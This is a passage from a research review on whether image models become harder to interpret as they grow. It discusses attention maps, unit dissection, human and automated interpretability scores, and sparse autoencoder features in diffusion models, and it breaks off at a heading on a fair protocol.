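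This is the clearest published support for version (b) among the attention studies discussed here, and it holds across five datasets. But *Seg4Diff* developed its method and chose its timestep on Stable Diffusion 3. It also found one standout block in that model (the ninth) and two in Flux (the twelfth and seventeenth). If Flux spreads the relevant information over more blocks, reading only one would lose more of it. Meng and colleagues, who combined maps from many blocks, got their best results from Flux, although they didn't test Stable Diffusion 3. Running their procedure on all three of *Seg4Diff*'s models would show whether the decline comes from the models or from reading only one block.

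### Whether attention shows cause

A map can outline the cat perfectly without showing that the word "cat" put it there. ConceptAttention, for example, maps extra words that cannot affect the image. When it locates a dragon in a picture whose prompt never mentioned one, it has found where the network represents a dragon, and some other word or the training data must explain why the dragon is there. A high segmentation score is evidence that the network's activity separates the objects, but it doesn't show which words produced them.

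Even ordinary cross-attention maps can be misleading. *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the word "bottle" drew strong attention on the neck of a bird, in a picture with no bottle. The paper's explanation is that the model matches every word it receives to the closest fit in the image. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) calls maps "misleading and inaccurate" when the model leaves out something in the prompt. For example, in a picture that was supposed to contain a cat and a frog but had no frog, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions.

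Attribution maps can be misleading when the model leaves out an object from the prompt. Tang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.0 draw pairs of objects, and found that the maps for the two objects overlapped more when the objects were similar, like a giraffe and a zebra. Overlap was also higher when the picture was wrong. The model drew both objects at least 72% of the time when the maps overlapped little, but at most 36% of the time when they overlapped heavily. A larger model that omits fewer objects should therefore have fewer misleading maps, unless something else about it makes them worse.

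Attention maps can also be used to predict a failure before the picture is finished. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the quality of the final picture from the maps in the first few timesteps. They report a correlation above 0.7 between estimated and measured quality across models including SDXL, Flux and Qwen-Image. When the map for "bird" was scattered, the bird usually came out badly. The maps of large, recent models therefore still carry useful information, but something else could be causing both the scattered map and the badly drawn bird.

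Attention weights are also hard to interpret because they measure how much of a word's value vector a position receives, but not what the vector contains. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The first adds a vector of length 0.08 and the second adds one of length 0.4, so the smaller weight has five times the effect. The location of a word's attention also isn't fully separate from the word's meaning. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion* (2024), a study of image editing, showed that a simple classifier can identify colors and animals from the attention maps alone, and that transferring a map from one prompt to another can make an edit fail.

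Intervening on attention gives stronger evidence. *Seg4Diff* blurred the attention from image positions to words in one block at a time, so that neighboring words exchanged some of their weight. Blurring the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3 produced pictures that no longer fit the prompt, while blurring other blocks mostly caused minor damage. This shows that attention in that block matters for following the prompt, but it doesn't test the map of any particular word, because the blur affects all the words at once.

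Park and colleagues (2024) multiplied the weights of selected heads by −2, a drastic step that reverses a head's contribution instead of just removing it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the look of copper vanished after they had done this to the 11 heads most relevant to materials, but it survived until they had done it to 71 of the least relevant ones. In SDXL, a sofa disappeared after 211 of the most relevant heads and was still visible after 711 of the least relevant. These results don't show that concepts are more spread out in the larger model, because copper and a sofa are different concepts and each figure comes from one example.

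A gentler version of the same intervention helped with ambiguous words, such as "Apple" meant as a brand. It strengthened the heads for the intended meaning and weakened those for the other. According to human raters, the share of misinterpreted pictures fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. The selected heads therefore do influence what the model draws for a word, at least in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Changing or deleting the word

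The direct way to check an attribution map is to change or delete the word, keep the starting noise the same, and see which pixels change. If the map for "cat" correctly shows the word's effect, the pixels should change most where the map is brightest.

Tang and colleagues' experiment with adjectives came close to this check. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while holding the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout. The shed turned gray or wooden along with the shovel. The attention map for "rusty" had also spread well beyond the shovel, so here it matched the result of the check. They tried only a few prompts of this kind and judged most of the results by eye.

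The example also shows a problem with scoring maps against outlines. Suppose a cat covers 20 positions in a picture and its shadow covers another 10 (invented numbers). Deleting "cat" from the prompt removes both, so a correct map for the word marks all 30 positions. That map's overlap with the outline of the cat is only 20/30, or 67%, while a map that marks only the cat scores 100%. If larger generators draw more realistic shadows and reflections, their maps could score lower even when they are correct.

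Deletion has its own complications. Even a small edit can rearrange the entire picture, and then nearly every pixel changes. One remedy is to repeat the test with many samples of starting noise and subtract the change that an unimportant edit causes. Another is to compare the network's estimates for a single timestep, before the pictures have a chance to diverge. For a noisy grid z_t, a prompt y and the same prompt without the word, y′, the effect at position p is

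Δ(p) = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))_p − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y′))_p‖²

where the subscript p picks out the estimate at that position. Both estimates start from the same grid, so any difference between them comes from the text. Averaging over several timesteps would cover both the layout and the details.

The result also depends on how the prompt is edited. Replacing "cat" with "dog" may leave the fur almost unchanged, which would wrongly suggest that "cat" had little effect on the fur. Deleting the word avoids this problem but also changes the vectors for the remaining words, because the text encoder mixes information between words. To isolate the information the model gets from the position of "cat", an investigator can block attention to that position and leave the rest of the prompt alone. In SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, the summary vector of the whole prompt would still carry some information about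 the cat. If deletion changes the cat much more than blocking does, the word must be acting largely through routes that its attention map doesn't cover.

Deletion has an advantage over attention maps for comparing model sizes because it doesn't depend on how the prompt enters the network. The same test works on a U-Net with cross-attention and on a joint-attention transformer, without selecting layers or removing special tokens. Researchers could run it on each model in a size series and measure how well the attention maps predict the resulting changes in the image. If the predictions get worse as models grow, attention is becoming a poorer guide to what words do. That result would come closer to version (b) than a decline in segmentation scores does.

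## Testing whether people can understand a model's units and features

Attribution maps link a word in the prompt to a region of the picture. Researchers can also pick a single unit or feature inside the network and study what it responds to. Version (c) of the claim is that this gets harder as models grow. The best-known study of an image generator's units compared training designs, not model sizes. The large studies that compare models of different sizes used image classifiers, which label pictures.

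### Matching a generator's units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied Progressive GANs, a type of generative adversarial network. Each one makes pictures of a single kind of scene, such as kitchens or churches. A unit here is one channel of a layer, and it produces a small grid of activity for every picture. To test whether a unit stands for trees, the researchers compared its activity with the places where trees appear:

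1. The program enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the picture and keeps the points where the activity exceeds a threshold.
2. A segmentation network, which learned from labeled photographs, marks the trees in the generated picture.
3. The program calculates the intersection over union of the two regions.

It averages both areas over many pictures before dividing, so the matching score for unit u and concept c is

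IoU(u, c) = E|A_u ∩ S_c| / E|A_u ∪ S_c|

where A_u is the region where the unit is active, S_c is the region with the label c, and E is the average over pictures. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in color, material and angle.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if it scored above 0.05 and agreed with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. The first condition is lenient, since two equal-sized regions with a score of 0.05 share less than a tenth of their area.

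They then compared three versions of the generator. The second version gave the discriminator, the network that judges the pictures during training, information about how much the pictures in a batch vary. With this change, over 40% more kinds of object, part and material had a matching unit. The third version also rescaled the activity at each position, which raised the number of matching units by 19%. A shorter account, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), says that the number of interpretable units rises with the quality of the model.

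This is evidence against a general tradeoff between image quality and interpretability, but not evidence about size, because neither change made the generator larger. The counts could also rise without the units becoming any clearer. A segmentation network is more likely to recognize realistic trees, so a unit that already produced trees might start to match only because the trees improved. More varied images also contain more kinds of object for units to match. The comparison covers one layer in three models, and Bau and colleagues warn that they did not design the method to compare the quality of GANs.

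A match shows only that a unit is active where trees appear. To find out whether units cause objects to appear, the researchers switched them off and on. In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank or thinned out but rarely vanished. Switching on 20 "door" units in a church generator added doors to buildings, but not to the sky or trees.

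People also looked through the units for ones that produced visible flaws and found 20 in about ten minutes. Switching these units off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14 on pictures where they were especially active, and raters preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time. Understanding some of this generator's units therefore helped people improve its pictures.

### Asking people which picture activates a unit

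A matching score can only find concepts that the segmentation network has labels for, so it misses unlabeled patterns that a person might recognize. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this limit in their study of nine image classifiers by asking people which of two new pictures activated a unit more. Before answering, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. The researchers tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

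The models' scores of about 80% didn't improve with more parameters or more training data. Training a ResNet-50 on 400 million pictures instead of 1 million made little difference. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest and smallest of the nine models.

An appendix defines a practically relevant difference as at least 10 percentage points, and the researchers chose the number of units based on that threshold. In their pilot study, the standard deviation of scores across units was 15 points. With 84 units per model, that gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points on the difference between two models, so the study could detect a 10-point effect of model size but could easily miss a 3-point one. Its largest model also has only 89 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as PixArt-Sigma's image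 network.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. The two new pictures in each trial were among those that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures, scores dropped sharply for both models they retested, and the units that people had found easy did not reliably stay easy. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is only part of what it does. The units in a larger model might differ from those in a smaller one in the rest of their behavior.

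The researchers also tried artificial example pictures, which a program adjusts until they activate the unit strongly. These helped less than real pictures for every model, and they helped least with the more accurate classifiers. Earlier researchers had developed the technique mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other models, and they wrote a procedure to choose two of the settings for each unit. The parts of the technique they did not adjust could still explain some of the drop in helpfulness for more accurate classifiers.

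### How far guessing gets

Participants can do better than random guessing in this test without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the nine least activating pictures all show corn, and so does one of the two new pictures, a participant can pick the other one.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They reran the test on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's activation range. These pictures give almost no information about what activates the unit, so scores should have fallen to 50%. They fell to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

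| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with real examples | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room left | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 leads on the original score, but subtracting the second row from the first reverses the order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a similar subtraction for explanations in general, taking the accuracy of people's predictions with an explanation and subtracting their accuracy without one.

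Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. ResNet-50 starts from a higher baseline, so it has less room to improve. Suppose people understand the unit in a share k of the trials, always answer those correctly, and otherwise do only as well as the baseline b. Their score is then k + (1 − k)b, which gives

k = (score − b) / (1 − b).

This is the last row of the table, and there the two models are practically tied.

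The reversal is also statistically weak. The baselines come from 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 1,840 for ViT-B/32. Their sampling error gives the 3.4-point difference a margin of error of about 3 points, not counting the error in the original scores. So the control experiment removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret but doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is.

It also weakens the conclusion that size makes no difference. The baselines of these two models differ by 6.4 points, about twice the difference between their original scores. If the other seven baselines vary as much, the nine similar scores could hide a real trend in either direction.

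### Scoring units without people

Human tests are too expensive to run on many models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published in 2024, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. For a new picture q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = similarity to the most activating examples − similarity to the least activating examples

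using the average similarity in each case. If q₊ is the picture that activates the unit and q₋ is the one that doesn't, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α controls how confident the choice is. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already been tested on, and had nothing else to fit.

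The score tracks human performance well. Its correlation with human scores across units was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that even a perfect measure could reach given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used the score to pick new units that should be especially easy or hard. In a test with 236 people, the "easy" units were easier than randomly chosen ones, and the "hard" units were harder.

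They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image classifiers. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human test covered only nine models and could easily have missed this pattern. Most of the variation came from the worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also had a large group of units close to chance. A low average can therefore mean that some of a model's units are unreadable while the rest are still clear.

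The correlation is with accuracy, which depends on training data and architecture as well as size, and it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. Within networks, wider layers tended to score higher, as the theory of superposition would predict, which suggests that widening a model might even help. But deeper layers also tended to score higher, and many networks get wider with depth, so width may not be the cause.

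Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a single ResNet-50 through training, which keeps the size constant. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training pictures, then declined over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognize. This resembles version (d), a tradeoff at fixed size. But this is one run of one classifier, and nobody tried to keep the units interpretable as accuracy rose.

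A high score doesn't always mean that a unit is informative. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its random units respond to color. Anyone could learn to predict such a unit while learning almost nothing about how a trained network recognizes a fish. Elimination can also raise the score, because the formula uses the least activating pictures as a participant would and doesn't correct for the baseline.

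### A different score and a different ranking

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, scored classifiers in another way and got nearly the opposite result. SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate a unit most, crops each one to the part that matters, and passes the crops through a network such as CLIP. Each crop becomes a vector v_i, and the unit's clarity is the average similarity between pairs:

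clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(v_i, v_j), over all i ≠ j

where n is the number of crops. With three crops whose pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, clarity is 0.7. A second measure splits the crops into two groups and checks how far apart the groups are, to detect units with two unrelated meanings. A third, redundancy, measures how closely each unit resembles its nearest match among the others. In tests with more than 200 people, the researchers report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and human judgments.

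By these measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks tended to be less interpretable. ResNet18, a narrow network, had more units with mixed meanings, while the larger ResNet101 had more redundant units. A ResNet-50 trained more extensively had clearer units than the standard version. However, the automated score for a ResNet-50 fell as training went on.

The results probably conflict partly because the researchers scored different layers. Dreyer and colleagues scored only the next-to-last layer, while the automated study averaged over all layers except the first and last. Longer training could make late units easier to understand and earlier ones harder.

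The two scores also measure different things. Dreyer and colleagues found that more extensive training gave a network more specific units. For example, it had a unit for the coat of a single dog breed, while the standard version had one for anything like a mop. Crops of one breed all look alike, so a specialized unit gets high clarity. A unit for stripes might respond to zebras, awnings and shirts, and get lower clarity even though people would name it immediately. The automated score measures only whether a new picture resembles the active examples more than the inactive ones, so the active examples don't have to be nearly identical.

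SemanticLens also rated vision transformers below ResNets, but its usual cropping technique didn't work on vision transformers, so the researchers used an approximation for them. Worse crops would include more background and lower the clarity score, even if the units were equally clear. The researchers left image generators to future work, but comparing a U-Net with a transformer would raise the same problem.

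### Pointing at features and describing them

After finding the flaw in the two-choice test, Colin and colleagues designed two tests that have no wrong picture to eliminate. They applied the tests to sparse-autoencoder features instead of single units, and compared six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and the twice-as-wide ViT-B, learned from labeled pictures. The other four were foundation models, trained for general use and the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions.

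The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying a fixed set of 559 pictures, so that each model had to account for the same content. This gave 500 to 1,300 different features per model. For a given feature, participants saw an artificial picture that strongly activated it, nine real pictures, and heat maps showing where the feature was active in each. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the checks.

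In the pointing test, participants saw a new picture and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. A raw score would depend on how spread out the feature is, so Colin and colleagues rescaled it. Let p be the share of points in the heat map that are less active than the clicked one, and p_μ the share that are less active than the map's average. The score is

0.5 × p / p_μ if p is below p_μ, and

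0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise.

A click on a point of average activity always scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is concentrated in a small area, so that 80% of points are below average. A click on a point more active than 96% of points then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16/0.20 = 0.90.

This doesn't quite equalize guessing, because random clicks score lower on concentrated features. A random click scores 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average, which is 0.35 for the concentrated feature and 0.50 for a feature with half its points below average. People don't click at random, though, and someone who always clicks the main object would score well whenever the feature is active there.

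In the describing test, participants wrote what they thought the feature represented. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each description fit the active parts of the example pictures (plausibility), where chance level is 0.19. They also scored how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (agreement), and asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

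| Model | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. They are the same size as ViT-B, so the gap must come from something other than size, such as how they were trained. The one comparison between sizes goes against version (c), because ViT-B scored higher than the smaller ViT-S on pointing and agreement and practically tied with it on plausibility.

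The confidence ratings suggest that asking people whether they understand a feature can be misleading. Of the six models, DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but the lowest scores for pointing and agreement.

The choice of pictures may have favored the two supervised models. The autoencoders' training data came from ImageNet, and the researchers selected features by their importance for ImageNet's categories. Models that learned from category labels are likely to have features that match those categories, while a foundation model's clearest features may represent things that ImageNet doesn't label. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a similar disadvantage in matching tests that used unfamiliar pictures.

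### How little six models can rule out

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and they describe the two as largely "orthogonal", or unrelated. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81, in either direction, to count as significant by the study's test, and even a strong tradeoff could easily fall short of that.

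Most of the correlations they found are negative, as the claimed tradeoff would predict. The correlation between pointing scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 (approximate 95% confidence interval −0.93 to 0.54), and the correlation between plausibility and segmentation performance was −0.77 (about −0.97 to 0.11). The correlations were close to zero for a third task, which tests whether a model can tell which parts of a picture belong to the same object. These results are compatible with a severe tradeoff, no tradeoff, or even a moderate benefit.

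The same caution applies to the correlations that did reach significance, because the researchers tried nine possible predictors on six models, and one or two could look strong by chance. The strongest predictor was locality, which is how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the picture. It had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Models also scored higher if they grouped objects into broad categories as people do.

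Locality is at least a plausible cause, since a feature that covers one wheel is easier to point to and name than one that covers half the street. Random clicks score lower on concentrated features, so they can't explain locality's advantage in the pointing test. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing and is also one of the most capable of the six models. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people did in their nine classifiers. That may be because they tested individual units instead of features, or because participants only chose between two whole pictures and never had to find the active spot.

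## Comparing features found by sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

The features that Colin and colleagues tested came from networks that analyze images. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, the same tool, to extract features from image generators, including the 12-billion-parameter Flux. Some of these features are easy to name, and activating them changes the picture as the name suggests. Large generators can therefore be interpreted at least partly. But the studies differ in almost every setting that affects the results, so they are weak evidence about how size affects interpretability.

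### How a sparse autoencoder works

At a given layer, a generator has a vector h of d numbers for each position in the picture. The autoencoder's encoder turns h into a longer list of feature strengths s, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_decs + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b and c to minimize the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones. Each column of W_dec is a feature, which is a direction in the layer's activity.

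The older L1 method has no fixed k. It sets only negative strengths to zero, and discourages the rest with a penalty on their sum:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣs_i

A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activity at a position on the cat's flank is (3, 4). A dictionary with one feature per unit needs both features to rebuild this. If only one feature can be active (k = 1), the best it can do is keep the second, which gives (0, 4) and a squared error of 9. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5, would rebuild the activity exactly. Training therefore favors directions that many positions share, and researchers hope that these stand for things like fur.

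With the L1 method and λ = 1, the best strength for that feature is 4.5 instead of 5, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Two autoencoders with identical features can therefore have different reconstruction errors just because one uses TopK and the other uses L1.

Researchers usually report the error as explained variance,

1 − Var(h − ĥ) / Var(h)

which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction.

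### Naming a feature and switching it on

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, the fast version of SDXL. To name a feature, they showed GPT-4o some pictures that did not activate the feature, then pictures that activated it more and more strongly, with the regions where it was inactive masked. The resulting names include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs".

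Naming a feature by its strongest examples is risky because things that occur together in pictures are hard to separate. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of smiling, which also changes the cheeks, the eyes and the shape of the face. A feature that is active on smiling faces might represent any of these.

Another method is to adjust an artificial picture until it activates the feature strongly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied this to a diffusion model and found a feature whose artificial pictures all had strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The real examples shared this diagonal composition but no object or texture, so someone looking for a shared object could easily have missed the pattern.

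To switch a feature on, researchers add its direction f to the activity at chosen positions:

h′ = h + af

Positive values of a strengthen the feature and negative values weaken it. A model that uses guidance exaggerates the difference between its estimate with the prompt and its estimate without it, so adding f to both mostly cancels out. Surkov and colleagues therefore add f to the estimate with the prompt and subtract it from the one without.

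### Four studies of image generators

Three other studies cover models of various sizes and architectures. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) used Flux Schnell, a version of Flux that can make a picture in one step. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 with DiT, an early diffusion transformer. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt.

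| | SDXL Turbo | Flux Schnell | *Revelio* | *D-Scope* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the image network | 2.6 billion | 12 billion | 783 to 900 million | 0.6 billion |
| Layers | 4 of 11 attention blocks | mainly block 18 | middle and later U-Net layers, five DiT blocks | 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 |
| Timesteps | one, pure noise | one, pure noise | six, from 0 to 500 out of 1,000 | one |
| Features in the dictionary | 640 to 5,120 | 64,000 in the main test | not given | 18,432 |
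| Features kept (k) | 5 to 160 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Explained variance | 43–79% for k up to 20 | typically 50–90% | not given | 85–99.97% |

The *D-Scope* figures for k and explained variance apply to its TopK autoencoders. None of the four studies reports what share of all learned features people can understand.

**SDXL Turbo.** Surkov and colleagues used CLIP image embeddings to measure how similar the pictures that most strongly activate a feature are to each other. In the block with the clearest features, the average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for single neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. They also generated pictures from an empty prompt with one feature switched on. These pictures matched the feature's name almost as well as the natural examples that activated it most (0.19 against 0.21, with random pictures at 0.12).

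In a larger test of steering, the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, and moved features from one picture to the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, moving features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than moving neurons or raw activity did, for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The features also worked on the full SDXL model without further training, so they don't depend on the one-step process that the autoencoders learned from.

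**Flux.** When Shabalin and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on Flux, over 99% of the features were dead, meaning they were practically never active. The reconstructions still explained more than 60% of the variance, because most of the variation in Flux's activity lies along a few dozen directions. Whitening the activity, which rescales it so that every direction varies equally, reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

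A researcher who stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that the largest model had almost no features to find. With attention maps and caption matching, too, methods developed on older models made newer ones look worse.

The team then had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe each feature from its strongest examples and judge whether the description fit individual pictures. Autoencoder features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons did extremely well. The test left out dead features, so a dictionary could have had a high average even if 99% of its features were dead.

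Steering Flux worked only when the prompt was related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed pictures made from "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Negative steering removed only small details. SDXL Turbo's features seem easier to use, but the two teams steered different kinds of layers in different ways. Neither team ran the other's test.

In Revelio, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram used photographs instead of generated pictures and averaged the activity over all positions to get a single vector for each photograph. GPT-4o sorted 100 of the most strongly active features in Stable Diffusion 1.5's best layer for pet photographs. It classed 47 as fine-grained, 41 as moderately specific and 11 as very coarse, and found no pattern in one. The researchers call these judgments noisy and sensitive to the wording of the instructions.

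Their main measure is the standard deviation of the class labels among the ten pictures that most activate a feature, where lower is better. On photographs of pets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 8.59, DiT's best block scored 9.05, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9.67. Because the measure is calculated from the breeds' label numbers, a feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 scores better than one that mixes breeds 1 and 37, even if the second pair looks more alike. Ten random pictures from the 37 breeds would score about 10, so the average feature was far from specific to one breed.

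The comparison is useful mainly because the models are close in size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 differ in their text encoders and training data, and those differences were enough to produce the largest gap between models. A similar gap between a small model and a large one would therefore be hard to attribute to size.

In D-Scope, Xu and colleagues found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well while using very few of its features. One autoencoder on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use. In later layers, reconstruction was generally worse but the autoencoders used more of their features. Centering the activity, by starting b at the average of h, increased the share of features in use in every comparison.

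They also measured coverage, the share of sampled features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures. Coverage shows how many features have enough examples to study, but it excludes rare ones. Even a clear giraffe feature would not count if it were active in fewer than 64 pictures.

To steer an image, a program compared a request such as "red dress" with each feature's example patches and chose one feature. The researchers measured that feature's effect against the improvement from adding the whole difference in activity between the original picture and the requested one. With the better of two ways of matching requests to features, the chosen feature achieved an average of 79% of that improvement on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro. These figures show a feature's best performance, because the researchers used the steering strength that scored highest in each case.

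### No comparison of sizes within one family

No published study seems to have trained sparse autoencoders on several sizes of the same image generator. The closest is *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which trained them on three sizes each of DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3. These networks take images as input but don't generate them, and the paper compared the sizes only by how well their features support classification.

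Two existing sets of generators would suit this comparison. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained diffusion transformers with 22 million and about 306 million parameters on the same data with the same optimizer and sampler. These would do for a first test, but they learned simple skills such as placing and rotating objects, so we might learn little about photographs from their features. Mei and colleagues' 12 U-Nets would be better because they learned from ordinary captioned pictures.

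The separate successes rule out an extreme form of version (c), in which large generators have no features that people can recognize, because Flux has some, and at least a few of them affect its pictures. But a handful of clear examples from a dictionary of 64,000 features doesn't show whether the typical feature is much harder to interpret than in smaller models, or easier.

The explained variances in the table don't show whether larger models are harder to reconstruct, either. SDXL Turbo's autoencoders explained less variance than those for the much smaller SANA-Sprint, but Surkov and colleagues reconstructed only the change that each block makes to the activity, while Xu and colleagues reconstructed the running total after the block. The table's figures for SDXL Turbo also come from autoencoders limited to 20 active features, compared with 64 for SANA-Sprint.

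### Why scores from two models are hard to compare

**Dictionary size.** Larger models usually have wider layers, so a researcher must choose between giving each model's autoencoder dictionary the same number of features and giving it the same multiple of the model's width. For example, *CMuon* (2026) gives widths of 768 for the transformer DiT-B and 1,152 for the larger DiT-XL. A dictionary of 18,432 features is 24 times DiT-B's width but only 16 times DiT-XL's. At 16 times its width, DiT-B's dictionary would have 12,288 features.

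Dictionary size changes the features a sparse autoencoder finds. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the width of a medical imaging model. The smallest had broad, less interpretable features, while the largest split features into finer ones and had many more dead features.

The autoencoders for Flux, the largest model, were trained on 30 million vectors, or about 470 per feature for a dictionary of 64,000 features. Surkov and colleagues collected 384 million vectors for each block of SDXL Turbo. Their largest dictionaries had 75,000 vectors per feature, about 160 times as many as Flux. If the Flux features were less clear, poor training of the autoencoder would be an obvious explanation.

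**Layer and timestep.** *D-Scope* compares two models of the same size, and which one has higher coverage depends on the layer. With centered TopK autoencoders, Nitro's coverage was 29 points higher than SANA-Sprint's at layer 8 but 23 points lower at layer 14. The best layer also depends on the images. In *Revelio*, a late layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the purest features for pet breeds, while the middle layer did best for broader object categories. Changing the timestep from 25 to 500 raised the pet score from 8.59 to 9.53, a difference nearly as large as that between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1.

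An autoencoder trained twice on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights between runs. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than L1 ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the results much more repeatable, though still "far from perfect". It suggests studying the problem across model sizes. *D-Scope* used one training run for each setting, so it can't show how much of the difference between two autoencoders is due to chance.

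Features can also look interpretable when a model has random weights and has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on random-weight language models across a wide range of sizes (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that features from random models tend to be simple, such as one that responds to a single token. In an image generator, the equivalent might be a feature for a color or an edge. Shabalin and colleagues raised this possibility for their own scores but did not test it.

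Subtracting a random-weight baseline can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a small model's features score 70 and a large model's score 75, while random-weight copies of the two models score 50 and 65, respectively. The large model has the higher score, but training added 20 points to the small model's score and only 10 to the large model's.

For this control, researchers would have to add noise to real photographs and run both the trained and the random model on them. A generator with random weights can't make pictures, so its own output would provide no meaningful examples of its features.

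### A fair protocol

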